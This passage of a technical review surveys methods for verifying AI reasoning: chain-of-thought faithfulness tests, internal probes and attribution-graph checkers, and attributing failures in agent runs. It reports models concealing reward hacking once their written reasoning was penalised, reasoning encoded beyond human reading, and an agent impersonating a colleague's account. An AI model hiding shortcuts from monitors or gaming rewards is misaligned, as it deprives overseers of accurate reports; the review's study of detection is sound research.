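Du and colleagues tested only whether readers can find the steps that affect the answer, which someone explaining a failure needs to identify. Their results don't show that readers can't find invalid steps, since a step can be false without affecting the answer, or valid and still determine it.

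#### Hints and resampling together

Resampling can also add detail to the hint test. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model, in thinking mode, 100 stories about personal conflicts. Online readers had clearly judged the writer of each story to be in the wrong. When the prompt added that an expert disagreed with that verdict, the share of responses siding with the writer rose from 37% to 95%.

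When the prompt left out the expert's opinion, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt included it. In most cases the prompt had already made the answer nearly certain, so even a step that mentioned the expert didn't change the outcome. A chain of reasoning can therefore acknowledge a hint, and pass the usual test, without containing the step that decided the answer.

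### When the task requires written reasoning

An important weakness of hint tests is that the model can use the hint without reasoning, by copying the suggested answer in a single pass through the network. Scott Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both report that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

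Theory would predict this, since a single pass is too short for a long calculation. Some experiments fit this explanation too. GPT-4o-mini carried the wrong number of buttons into its answer because it was using the written total. Du and colleagues found more solutions with a consequential step in harder problem sets, and almost every solution to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, had at least one.

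Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its researchers noticed that the unfaithful chains had seldom helped the models reach their answers, and acknowledge that their questions weren't difficult enough to require a chain of thought. To test the idea, they trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems so that it would use its reasoning more. The rate at which it mentioned hints at first rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

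Anthropic also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This seems to contradict the argument, but a model can copy the answer from a hint however hard the question is. A fairer test would use hints so hard to exploit that the model has to work through them in writing.

Even if the argument is right, it does more to show that the written steps are necessary than that they are complete. A model that needs to write down its intermediate results can still leave out why it chose one approach over another, or that it knew how the answer would be graded. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in their reasoning in ways that people can't read. Written steps are therefore more reliable for finding an error in a long calculation than for finding out whether the model took a shortcut.

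### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

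Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Hacking-related words fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also became less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

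Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and the model was not Gemini 4 Argon or any other that Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

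Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone monitoring that run only by counting references to hacking would have seen them fall by more than half and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

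## Checking a step by measuring the computation inside the network

Because written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer, some researchers look for errors by measuring the network's internal computation. These measurements contain information about which steps are wrong, but there is little evidence so far that they detect errors better than a capable model that reads the text. In long reasoning, they rarely show where a solution failed.

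### Three depths of access

The shallowest measurement uses the probabilities a model gave to the tokens it wrote. Suppose the model in the cosine problem gave "180" a probability of 55% and "360" a probability of 40% when it wrote cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Probabilities this close would be a reason to check the step. If "180" had a probability of 99%, the same false step would look safe, because the probability measures how strongly the model favored the token, not whether the step is true.

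As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers record the hidden states for many steps labelled correct or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. The simplest probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the step is wrong. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about errors, but it does not show what went wrong or whether the model used that information.

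Attribution graphs offer the most detail. They show approximately which internal features influenced an output and how strongly, so they might explain why a model wrote a particular step. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives the graph for one competition problem that a model got wrong. The wrong token got most of its support from built-in biases, mainly the marker that opens the input, and very little from the written reasoning. If the graph is accurate, the written steps were not the main cause of the error.

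### From a network to a graph to a verdict

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta, 2026) introduced a step checker based on attribution graphs, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that writes out steps but doesn't reason at length.

Each layer of the network contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block whose internal numbers are hard to interpret individually. The researchers replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider network they trained to produce the same output from the same input while using few of its units. Each transcoder had 131,072 units, called features, and only the 128 most active could be nonzero at any token. With so few active at once, a feature is more likely to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as multiplication.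 Transcoders copy the MLPs imperfectly, so everything that follows describes the modified model.

Next, they traced an attribution graph for each step at its last token. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. A connection's weight is the activation of the feature at its start multiplied by that feature's effect on the node at its end. For example, if a multiplication feature has an activation of 4 and an effect of 0.5 on the token "times", it adds 2 to that token's score. The software works backwards from the output and keeps the strongest connections.

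A graph with thousands of nodes is too large for a simple classifier to handle, so Zhao and colleagues summarised each one as a list of numbers. These include how many features were active in each layer, how strong the activations were, how densely the nodes were connected and how long the shortest path was from the problem's tokens to the output. The list also includes the probability of the most likely next token, so CRV uses evidence from the model's output as well as from its internal computation.

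Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. The classifier consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The training data had to come from this model, because existing collections of labelled steps contain only text. Zhao and colleagues had it solve Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions and the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. For the two synthetic tasks, they kept a label only if a program and a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone and gave it the correct final answer. They discarded all steps after the first error.

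### How well the graphs predict wrong steps

The main measure in this work is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong steps a checker catches against the share of correct steps it flags, as the checker's threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. Say two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct steps score 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong step has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 75%.

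| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |
| Precision at that setting | 0.24% | 3.0% | 7.8% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks, by a wide margin on arithmetic. But AUROC doesn't reflect how rare errors are, unlike the precision in the last row, which is calculated from the rates above it. On Boolean problems, only about one flagged step in 420 is wrong. Flagging steps at random would do almost as well, because one step in 500 is wrong.

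A user who accepted missing more errors would get better precision. Averaged over all catch rates, precision was 28.9% on arithmetic and 14.3% on GSM8K, but still only 1.0% on Boolean problems. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument rather than propose it as a practical checker, and say it needs orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives.

The comparison also omits the most obvious competitor, a critic that reads the step. The baselines all used output probabilities or hidden states. On the synthetic tasks, a short program can check most steps. On GSM8K, the labels came from a language model that read the text, so any disagreement with that model counts as a mistake by CRV. The experiment therefore can't show that measuring the computation works better than reading the step.

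The labels are imperfect too. On about 700 steps from the synthetic tasks, the larger model agreed with people 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26 between the model and people, compared with 0.42 between people. The researchers removed steps after the first error, where most disagreements occurred, so the labels they kept are probably more accurate than the full set.

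#### What the classifier may have learned

Zhao and colleagues argue that errors show up in the graph's structure, but their own tests only partly support this. Removing the measurements of the graph's shape lowered AUROC on arithmetic by 1.6 points, while removing the statistics on individual features, such as how active they were, lowered it by 4.2 points. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, a 2026 paper on answering questions from retrieved documents, gives shape a larger role. It found that correct answers had deeper, better-connected graphs and that unfaithful answers had fragmented ones.

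Another test measured the graph one step early, before the model had written the step in question. On arithmetic, AUROC was 86.0 before the step and 92.5 after it, which suggests that carrying out the step adds evidence of the error. On the word problems in GSM8K, AUROC was 70.3 before the step and 70.2 after it. Since a measurement taken before the step can't record the mistake itself, the classifier may mostly have learned to recognise when the next step in a word problem will be hard.

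CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. On GSM8K, it scored 57.0 after training on arithmetic, which was below the best baseline, and 44.4 after training on Boolean problems, which was worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored the results on arithmetic and GSM8K, but the score on Boolean problems was 65.2 instead of 75.9. Using CRV on a new kind of problem would probably require labelled steps from problems of that kind.

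### Turning one feature off

The most interesting result is the repair of an arithmetic error. When evaluating (7*((5+9)+7)), the model multiplied before finishing the sum inside the brackets.

| Step | Original solution | With one feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

CRV flagged step 2, and the classifier's most informative measurements pointed to an unusually active feature near the end of the network. Zhao and colleagues traced it to a feature associated with multiplication. When they reran the solution up to the mistake and set that feature's activation to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the correct answer, 147.

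Reading the text would also locate this error, since 7 × 14 ignores the brackets. The intervention adds evidence that the model multiplied too early at least partly because this feature was active. It is weaker evidence that the feature was malfunctioning. Multiplication and addition were the only operations in the expression, so a model that couldn't multiply would most likely add.

In a second case, the model was evaluating −(5+(4*9)) and reached 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41. The multiplication signal was too strong in the first problem and too weak in the second. The activation alone doesn't show whether the signal is too strong or too weak, so somebody had to work out what the model should have done before deciding how to change it. These are two selected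 reprairs on one 8-billion-parameter model, and there is no success rate for a larger set of errors.

### Probes compared with checkers that read the text

The probes Zhao and colleagues used as baselines did little better than guessing, but they were simple. Each used a step's average hidden state in a single layer. For GSM8K, the best layer was layer 0, which represents the input tokens before the network has done any computation on them. The GSM8K data also contained only about 580 wrong steps for training.

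*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a more capable probe on about 32,000 solutions. The probe reads every layer's hidden states at every token in a step. The paper compared it with process reward models up to 810 times larger, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On GSM8K, the probe scored 0.67, while CRV's attribution graphs scored 0.14 in a separate experiment. A random ranking would score about 0.06 in either one. The experiments used different models, and *ReProbe* also kept steps after the first error, which may be easier to flag. Even so, the gap is large enough to doubt that attribution graphs extract more information about errors than a good probe does.

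For Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, the probe averaged 0.498 on mathematics and the best reward model averaged 0.514. On planning and general knowledge, the probe led 0.667 to 0.595, even though it had also trained only on mathematics. This might mean that a model's hidden states reflect its own uncertainty in a way that carries over between subjects.

A text-reading model again supplied the test labels, in this case DeepSeek-R1, which had access to the correct answers and matched human labels about 90% to 95% of the time. Ni and colleagues didn't compare the probes with a critic of that kind, so their result shows that probes can compete with 7- and 8-billion-parameter reward models, but not whether they can compete with the best text-reading models.

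Probes also need much less computation, since the network has already computed the hidden states while writing the solution. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) used a 2-million-parameter network to choose the best of eight solutions. In 15 of 16 settings, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter checker that read only the text. A 7-billion-parameter reward model still did better on the harder mathematics. HSRM scores whole solutions, so it can help someone choose an answer but doesn't locate errors.

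Locating the first error is harder. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) treats the hidden states of successive steps as points on a path and looks for a sudden departure from the path of correct reasoning. One version measures each step's distance from the correct steps in the same solution. Its results held up across models and datasets, but it requires knowing in advance which steps are correct. A version that works without these labels beat other internal methods on familiar data but did far worse on new models and datasets. The paper also notes that, even with better training, no method based on hidden states is guaranteed to find an error if those states look the same as in correct reasoning.

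### Comparing internal activity with the written step

Two methods from 2026 for detecting unfaithful reasoning check whether the text matches the computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CIE-Scorer, which represents each chain of thought in two ways. The first representation comes from attribution graphs for tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a change alters what follows. The second comes from the model's hidden states as it processes the written sentences. CIE-Scorer classifies the chain as unfaithful if the distance between the two representations is large.

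This is closer to an ordinary classifier than to a direct measurement of the mismatch. During training, the researchers adjust the representations so that chains labelled faithful have small distances and chains labelled unfaithful have large ones. The distance therefore reflects whatever separates the two sets of labels.

On four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench, CIE-Scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 60.8 to 79.7. It beat the best competing method by 1.4 to 4.2 points. On three of the four datasets, that method was a language model reading the text. CRV ran out of memory on two of the datasets. CIE-Scorer cut peak memory by about half because it traces fewer tokens.

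FaithCoT-Bench's experts assigned their labels from the text alone, which limits what we can conclude from these gains. If an internal measurement correctly flagged a convincing rationalisation that the experts had accepted, the benchmark would count the flag as an error.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate hidden states into words. Their method, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in one layer's hidden state would affect the words the model later produces. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful answers to the same questions and found words, such as "provided" and "assess", that the hidden states of the faithful answers aligned with more strongly. A classifier then scores a new chain of thought by how strongly its hidden states align with those words in each layer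 and each fifth of the text.

Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best baselines. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier from one FaithCoT-Bench dataset kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when applied to another. These percentages overstate how well it transferred. A drop from 0.72 to 0.64, for instance, would keep 89% of the score but lose about a third of the advantage over guessing.

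Four of the datasets use the same expert labels as CIE-Scorer. The fifth, BonaFide, has firmer ground truth because it uses a hint test. The dataset keeps only chains whose answer followed a misleading hint, and counts those that acknowledge the hint as faithful. VERITAS scored highest there, at 0.852 and 0.884. But a reader who knows about the hint can check the text for an acknowledgement. The baseline language models that tried this scored only 0.581 and 0.425, but they had just 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do much better.

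A more basic problem with calling this a measurement of the model's computation is that, for most chains, VERITAS measures how one network processes text that another network wrote. Ten models wrote the chains in BonaFide and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B and recorded that model's activity. These recordings can reveal patterns in the text that signal unfaithfulness, but not a calculation that the original model did and left out of its reasoning.

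### Long solutions by reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues avoided models that reason at length, because searching and backtracking can obscure the computation behind a single step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems.

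They looked for the point of no return instead of marking invalid steps. They had the model continue each failed solution several times from every second step and counted how often it reached the right answer. The point of no return is the first step from which the success rate stays at or below 10%. Like completion-based labels, it can differ from the first error. Some failed solutions have no such point because the model could still have recovered at every step they tested, while in others the model had almost no chance from the start.

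A probe that predicted whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than the text classifier's, and this probe's wasn't.

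The probe was also least reliable on the failures that are most important for a step checker to catch. For the larger model, it gave 81% of the failed solutions with a point of no return at least an even chance of reaching a correct answer, compared with 47% of those that had stayed recoverable. A second probe, trained on the success rates, used the same hidden states but ranked the two groups in the opposite order. So a probe's warnings depend heavily on how researchers train it.

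The researchers compared the probes' accuracy in locating the point of no return with that of a simple rule that ignores the reasoning. The rule always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length, because failures typically come 70% to 75% of the way through. A guess counted as right if it fell within two steps of the target. With the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task failed to beat the rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 solutions. Averaging five such probes beat the rule, but only under one of two training schemes. With the larger model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

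This doesn't prove the information is missing. The target steps come from as few as four continuations each, so many may be slightly wrong. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main reason for the poor results. The software also recorded some hidden states from the wrong position in the text.

Transcoders did somewhat better at a different task, distinguishing solutions that had a point of no return from those that had almost no chance from the start. A classifier using transcoder features beat the best method without access to the network's internals by 0.055 in AUROC for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller one. The classifier works only on finished solutions already known to be wrong, but it could help a developer decide whether to retry a failed problem or use a better model.

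Rerunning the model is a more direct way to find where a solution failed. A search that repeatedly narrowed the interval, like the binary search in algorithmic debugging, came within two steps of the point of no return in 80.4% of cases after checking an average of 6.6 places per solution. That figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same continuations that had defined the target. The search also needs a known correct answer and several new continuations at each place, which a probe would avoid.

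## Finding the decisive mistake in records of failed agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a web browser, until it finishes a task or gives up. Its trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, messages and tool calls. When an agent fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. Failure attribution is the task of identifying that step from the trajectory.

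### Long runs and late symptoms

The record of an agent's run is much harder to check than a single solution. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents fixing software problems often take more than 40 steps, and that a long record can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Tools and websites add noisy or incomplete information. A traditional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can continue after a bad decision and give a wrong answer many steps later. The agent may also behave differently on a second attempt, so developers can't count on reproducing the failure.

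*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. These reports were true, so a checker that judged each turn separately might find nothing wrong.

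Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the fault occurred 18% of the way through. The median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures depend on one language model's reading of the records, but they suggest that the records often contain evidence of the error that a careful reader could find.

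### What makes a mistake decisive

A failed run can contain many mistakes. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked 22 in a single run, many of them repeats of the same unsuccessful search. To choose among them, researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on a run that never took place.

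The definition fails when a run contains two independent fatal mistakes. Suppose an agent has to add the populations of two towns, and it misreads the first figure at step 5 and the second at step 12. Correcting either step alone still leaves a wrong total, so neither mistake counts as decisive.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for the smallest set of steps that would save the run if corrected together, which here is steps 5 and 12. In its experiments, though, it mostly looks for a single step, to match the available labels. *SearchAuditor* (2026) discards runs in which several errors matter about equally, so its results don't cover them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that its annotators agree contributed to the failure.

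The example also assumes that the agent would misread the second figure again. In a real rerun, the model regenerates everything after the corrected step. If it misreads the second figure only half the time, half the reruns succeed after step 5 is corrected, but none succeed after only step 12 is corrected, because the first wrong figure is already in the record. Whether step 5 is decisive then depends on how often a correction must lead to success.

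Another difficulty is that agents can recover from a failure. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agents don't recover. In one run they discuss, earlier annotators had blamed step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't open some documents. The orchestrator, which directs the other agents, gave the job to a file-handling agent instead, and the run continued. Barke and colleagues blame step 33, where the file-handling agent tried to read a file from a path that didn't exist and the run never recovered.

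Both labels are defensible. If the browser had opened the documents at step 3, the run might never have reached the bad file path, so step 3 could still count as the decisive mistake under the counterfactual definition. A developer who already has a working fallback would learn more from step 33. But calling a mistake "unrecoverable" also means judging a run that didn't happen, since the agent could have tried the correct path next.

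### 184 failed runs with human labels

The earlier label for that run comes from Who&When (2025), the benchmark that most of this research uses. It contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web research or other tools. In 126 of them, a manager agent assembled a team of specialists for the question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and agents for web browsing, files and code. Those runs average 52 steps, and the longest has 130 (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*).

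Human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The benchmark scores checkers separately on naming the agent and the step. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times, so a checker can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

The labels are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues compared them with the origin of the fault, meaning the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Their annotator placed the origin before the labelled step in 37 of 88 runs. The labels can still be right, since the earliest deviation need not be the step whose correction would have saved the run. But in those 37 runs, a developer would examine a different step depending on whether they followed the label or the origin.

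A text search of the raw records revealed a more serious problem. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. For most of these runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

Barke and colleagues describe a Magentic-One run in which the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded, and a filter blocked the run at step 51. They blame the false assumption and treat the block as a later symptom. That may be right, but the assumption wasn't decisive if the filter would also have stopped the corrected run, and the record alone doesn't show whether it would have.

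The records are also incomplete. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks include only the agents' outputs and omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. A step that looks careless may have been reasonable given what the agent had seen.

### Three ways to read a record, and two ways to add structure

The first three procedures tested on Who&When all use a general language model as a critic. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole trajectory and names a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads one step at a time and decides at each whether the decisive error has occurred. In binary search, as in algorithmic debugging, its answers determine which half of the remaining steps to search next.

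AgentRx gives the critic additional evidence by checking steps against constraints. It generates these from the tools' specifications, any policy the agent must follow, and the trajectory so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what test the step must pass. In one retail task, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, so AgentRx generated a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match. A program checks constraints like this one, while a language model checks those that require interpretation. The critic then reads the trajectory with a log of the violations and chooses the step it judges to be the decisive mistake.

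Barke and colleagues tested several versions with GPT-5 as the critic. On 39 retail runs, the best version raised the share of runs in which the critic found the exact step of the decisive mistake from 29.9% to 42.7%. On 44 Magentic-One runs, the share rose from 32.6% to 36.4%, a gain of fewer than two runs. The log can also mislead the critic, as in the PDF run, where AgentRx blamed the content filter because the violation it had found was a late symptom.

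FALAT and DeFA look for the origin of an error by following dependencies between steps. FALAT first describes how the task should go without reading the intermediate steps, because steps that follow an early mistake can be consistent with it. It then labels how suspicious steps relate to each other, for example whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or introduces a new error. It discards steps that only pass on an earlier error. For each remaining step, a language model judges whether correcting it would lead to the right answer.

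DeFA, the method presented in *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), maps how steps use earlier results and traces how suspicious results spread. In one run, a web agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared them at step 16, and the system gave its answer at step 19. The table from step 12 included *Demon Slayer*, but the assistant left it out and counted five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the answer back through these steps and correctly identified step 16 as the decisive mistake.

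Deng and colleagues ran several methods on all 184 runs with three recent models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the range across the models.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
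| AgentRx | 49.5–59.8% | 35.9–39.7% | 64.7–67.9% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

Reading the whole record at once works reasonably well for identifying the responsible agent but poorly for identifying the decisive step. DeFA found the exact step about three times as often, but still missed it in around half of the runs. The methods' scores are closer when guesses within three steps count as correct, but that standard is lenient because most of the runs are short. In a ten-step run, a guess near the middle is within three steps of seven of the ten steps.

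AgentRx beat binary search by only one to seven points here. AgentRx may be at a disadvantage with these labels, because Barke and colleagues designed it to find the first unrecoverable failure.

Binary search also depends heavily on the model. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried it with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, it found the decisive mistake in only 2.7% of the short runs, whereas a random guess would be right more than 11% of the time.

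Rafi and colleagues report FALAT's results separately for the two kinds of run. Its best scores were 46.0% on the short runs, with MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on the Magentic-One runs, with DeepSeek V3.2. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT scored 25.9% on the Magentic-One runs, so its combined score with that model works out to about 40% over all 184 runs. That is lower than DeFA's score, but the two methods were tested with different models, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

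Following dependencies accounts for only part of FALAT's performance. With GPT-5.4 Mini, removing the labels for relations between steps lowered accuracy on short runs from 42.0% to 37.3%. Removing the summaries that FALAT makes at several levels of detail lowered it to 31.7%.

### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Labeling individual steps is expensive, but a program can often detect that a run has failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore developed SOAP, which learns from failed runs without labels showing where they went wrong. SOAP runs each trajectory through an open model, averages the model's hidden states over each step, and finds the main directions in which these averages vary. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mostly reflect ordinary steps. SOAP therefore gives a high error score to a step that varies little along a chosen band of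 them.

A later step that inherited the mistake often gets the highest score, a problem the researchers call "downstream contamination". SOAP corrects for this by using the model's attention weights to estimate how much each step draws on earlier ones. It then adds part of each later step's score to the earlier steps it depends on.

Suppose an early step scores 0.6 and the final step scores 0.8. If only the final step uses the early one, and SOAP passes back 60% of the final step's score, the early step's score rises to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.08. The final step's score stays at 0.8 because nothing comes after it.

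With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. The best competing method with the same model scored 39.7% and 21.8%. Passing scores back raised SOAP's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the Magentic-One runs, equivalent to one more correct answer over three passes through 29 test runs.

SOAP still needs some step labels. The researchers used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, including the band of directions. The choice of band matters a great deal. On short runs, before any scores were passed back, the chosen band scored 39.2%, compared with 12.7% for the leading directions and 6.4% for the last ones.

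*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a separate step scorer by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to a step before and after reinforcement learning. The paper reports that, on Who&When, this method came close to the accuracy of one trained specifically for failure attribution.

### Information that a model doesn't report

A critic model that picks the wrong step as the decisive mistake may still represent the right one internally. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested this with seven open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained simple probes to recognise the step labelled as the decisive mistake, using a model's hidden state at the end of each step. For a new run, they took the highest-scoring step as the prediction.

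Researchers have also tried an intervention called grafting, which uses two groups of a model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. Heads in the first group tend to focus on the faulty step, and heads in the second strongly influence which step number the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and pushes the second group towards the winning step.

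| Method | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, best prompt for each | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Small models, grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Small models, probes | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The probes beat the best prompt for every model, on both the short runs and the Magentic-One runs. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". As with other probes, the result shows that the hidden states contain useful information, not that the models know which step is at fault. The probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the prompted models had no such training. In the short runs, the decisive error comes early on average, and a probe might learn patterns like this without detecting the mistake itself. Even the probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter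 model scored 36.5%.

Grafting is better evidence that a model can use this information, because it changes the model's own answer. But grafting also benefits from labels, because the researchers used them to choose which attention heads vote.

The last row may matter most to someone debugging an agent. GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly, scored 52.4% on the short runs and 35.7% on the Magentic-One runs, higher than any small model's probe on either set. Judging from the percentages, there were only 63 short runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so small differences could be due to chance. As with VERITAS, the hidden states come from the model reading the text, which may not be the model that made the mistake.

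### Judging a correction and running it

All the Who&When scores above measure agreement with labels that people assigned by reading the records. FALAT and DeFA consider what a correction would do, but they use a language model to predict the corrected run instead of executing it. The labels in Barke and colleagues' own benchmark also come from human readers. *ReCast* (2026) replaces most of the human reading with votes by three leading models. On 1,496 failed runs, the models' valid answers were unanimous for only 766, and people had to choose the label for 384.

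*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that finding the cause of a failure requires running the alternative, because reading the record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Several projects run such alternatives. *AgenTracer* (2025) builds training labels by correcting steps in failed runs and inserting faults into successful ones. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), DoVer tests edits to an agent's messages or plans by running them.

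Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with about 12,000 failed runs, also inserts errors into runs that had succeeded. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA located 76% to 80% of the errors. The all-at-once procedure located 68% to 72%, compared with less than 18% on Who&When. As with planted errors in mathematics, inserted errors may be easier to spot, but their labels are also more certain. Either difference could explain the higher scores, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which one does.

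A single rerun isn't conclusive either. An agent that normally succeeds 60% of the time will fail in 40% of reruns even when nobody inserts an error. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this by comparing reruns that change an action with reruns that repeat the original. In a hypothetical case where the changed action succeeds in seven of ten reruns and the original in five, the estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, not 70. Ten reruns of each would be far too few to measure that difference reliably.

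A diagnosis scores well in *ReplayRCA* if it leads to an effective intervention, even if that intervention isn't at the earliest cause. For example, a well-placed instruction at step 20 could rescue a run that first went wrong at step 5. The score is useful for repairing the agent but doesn't show where the fault began.

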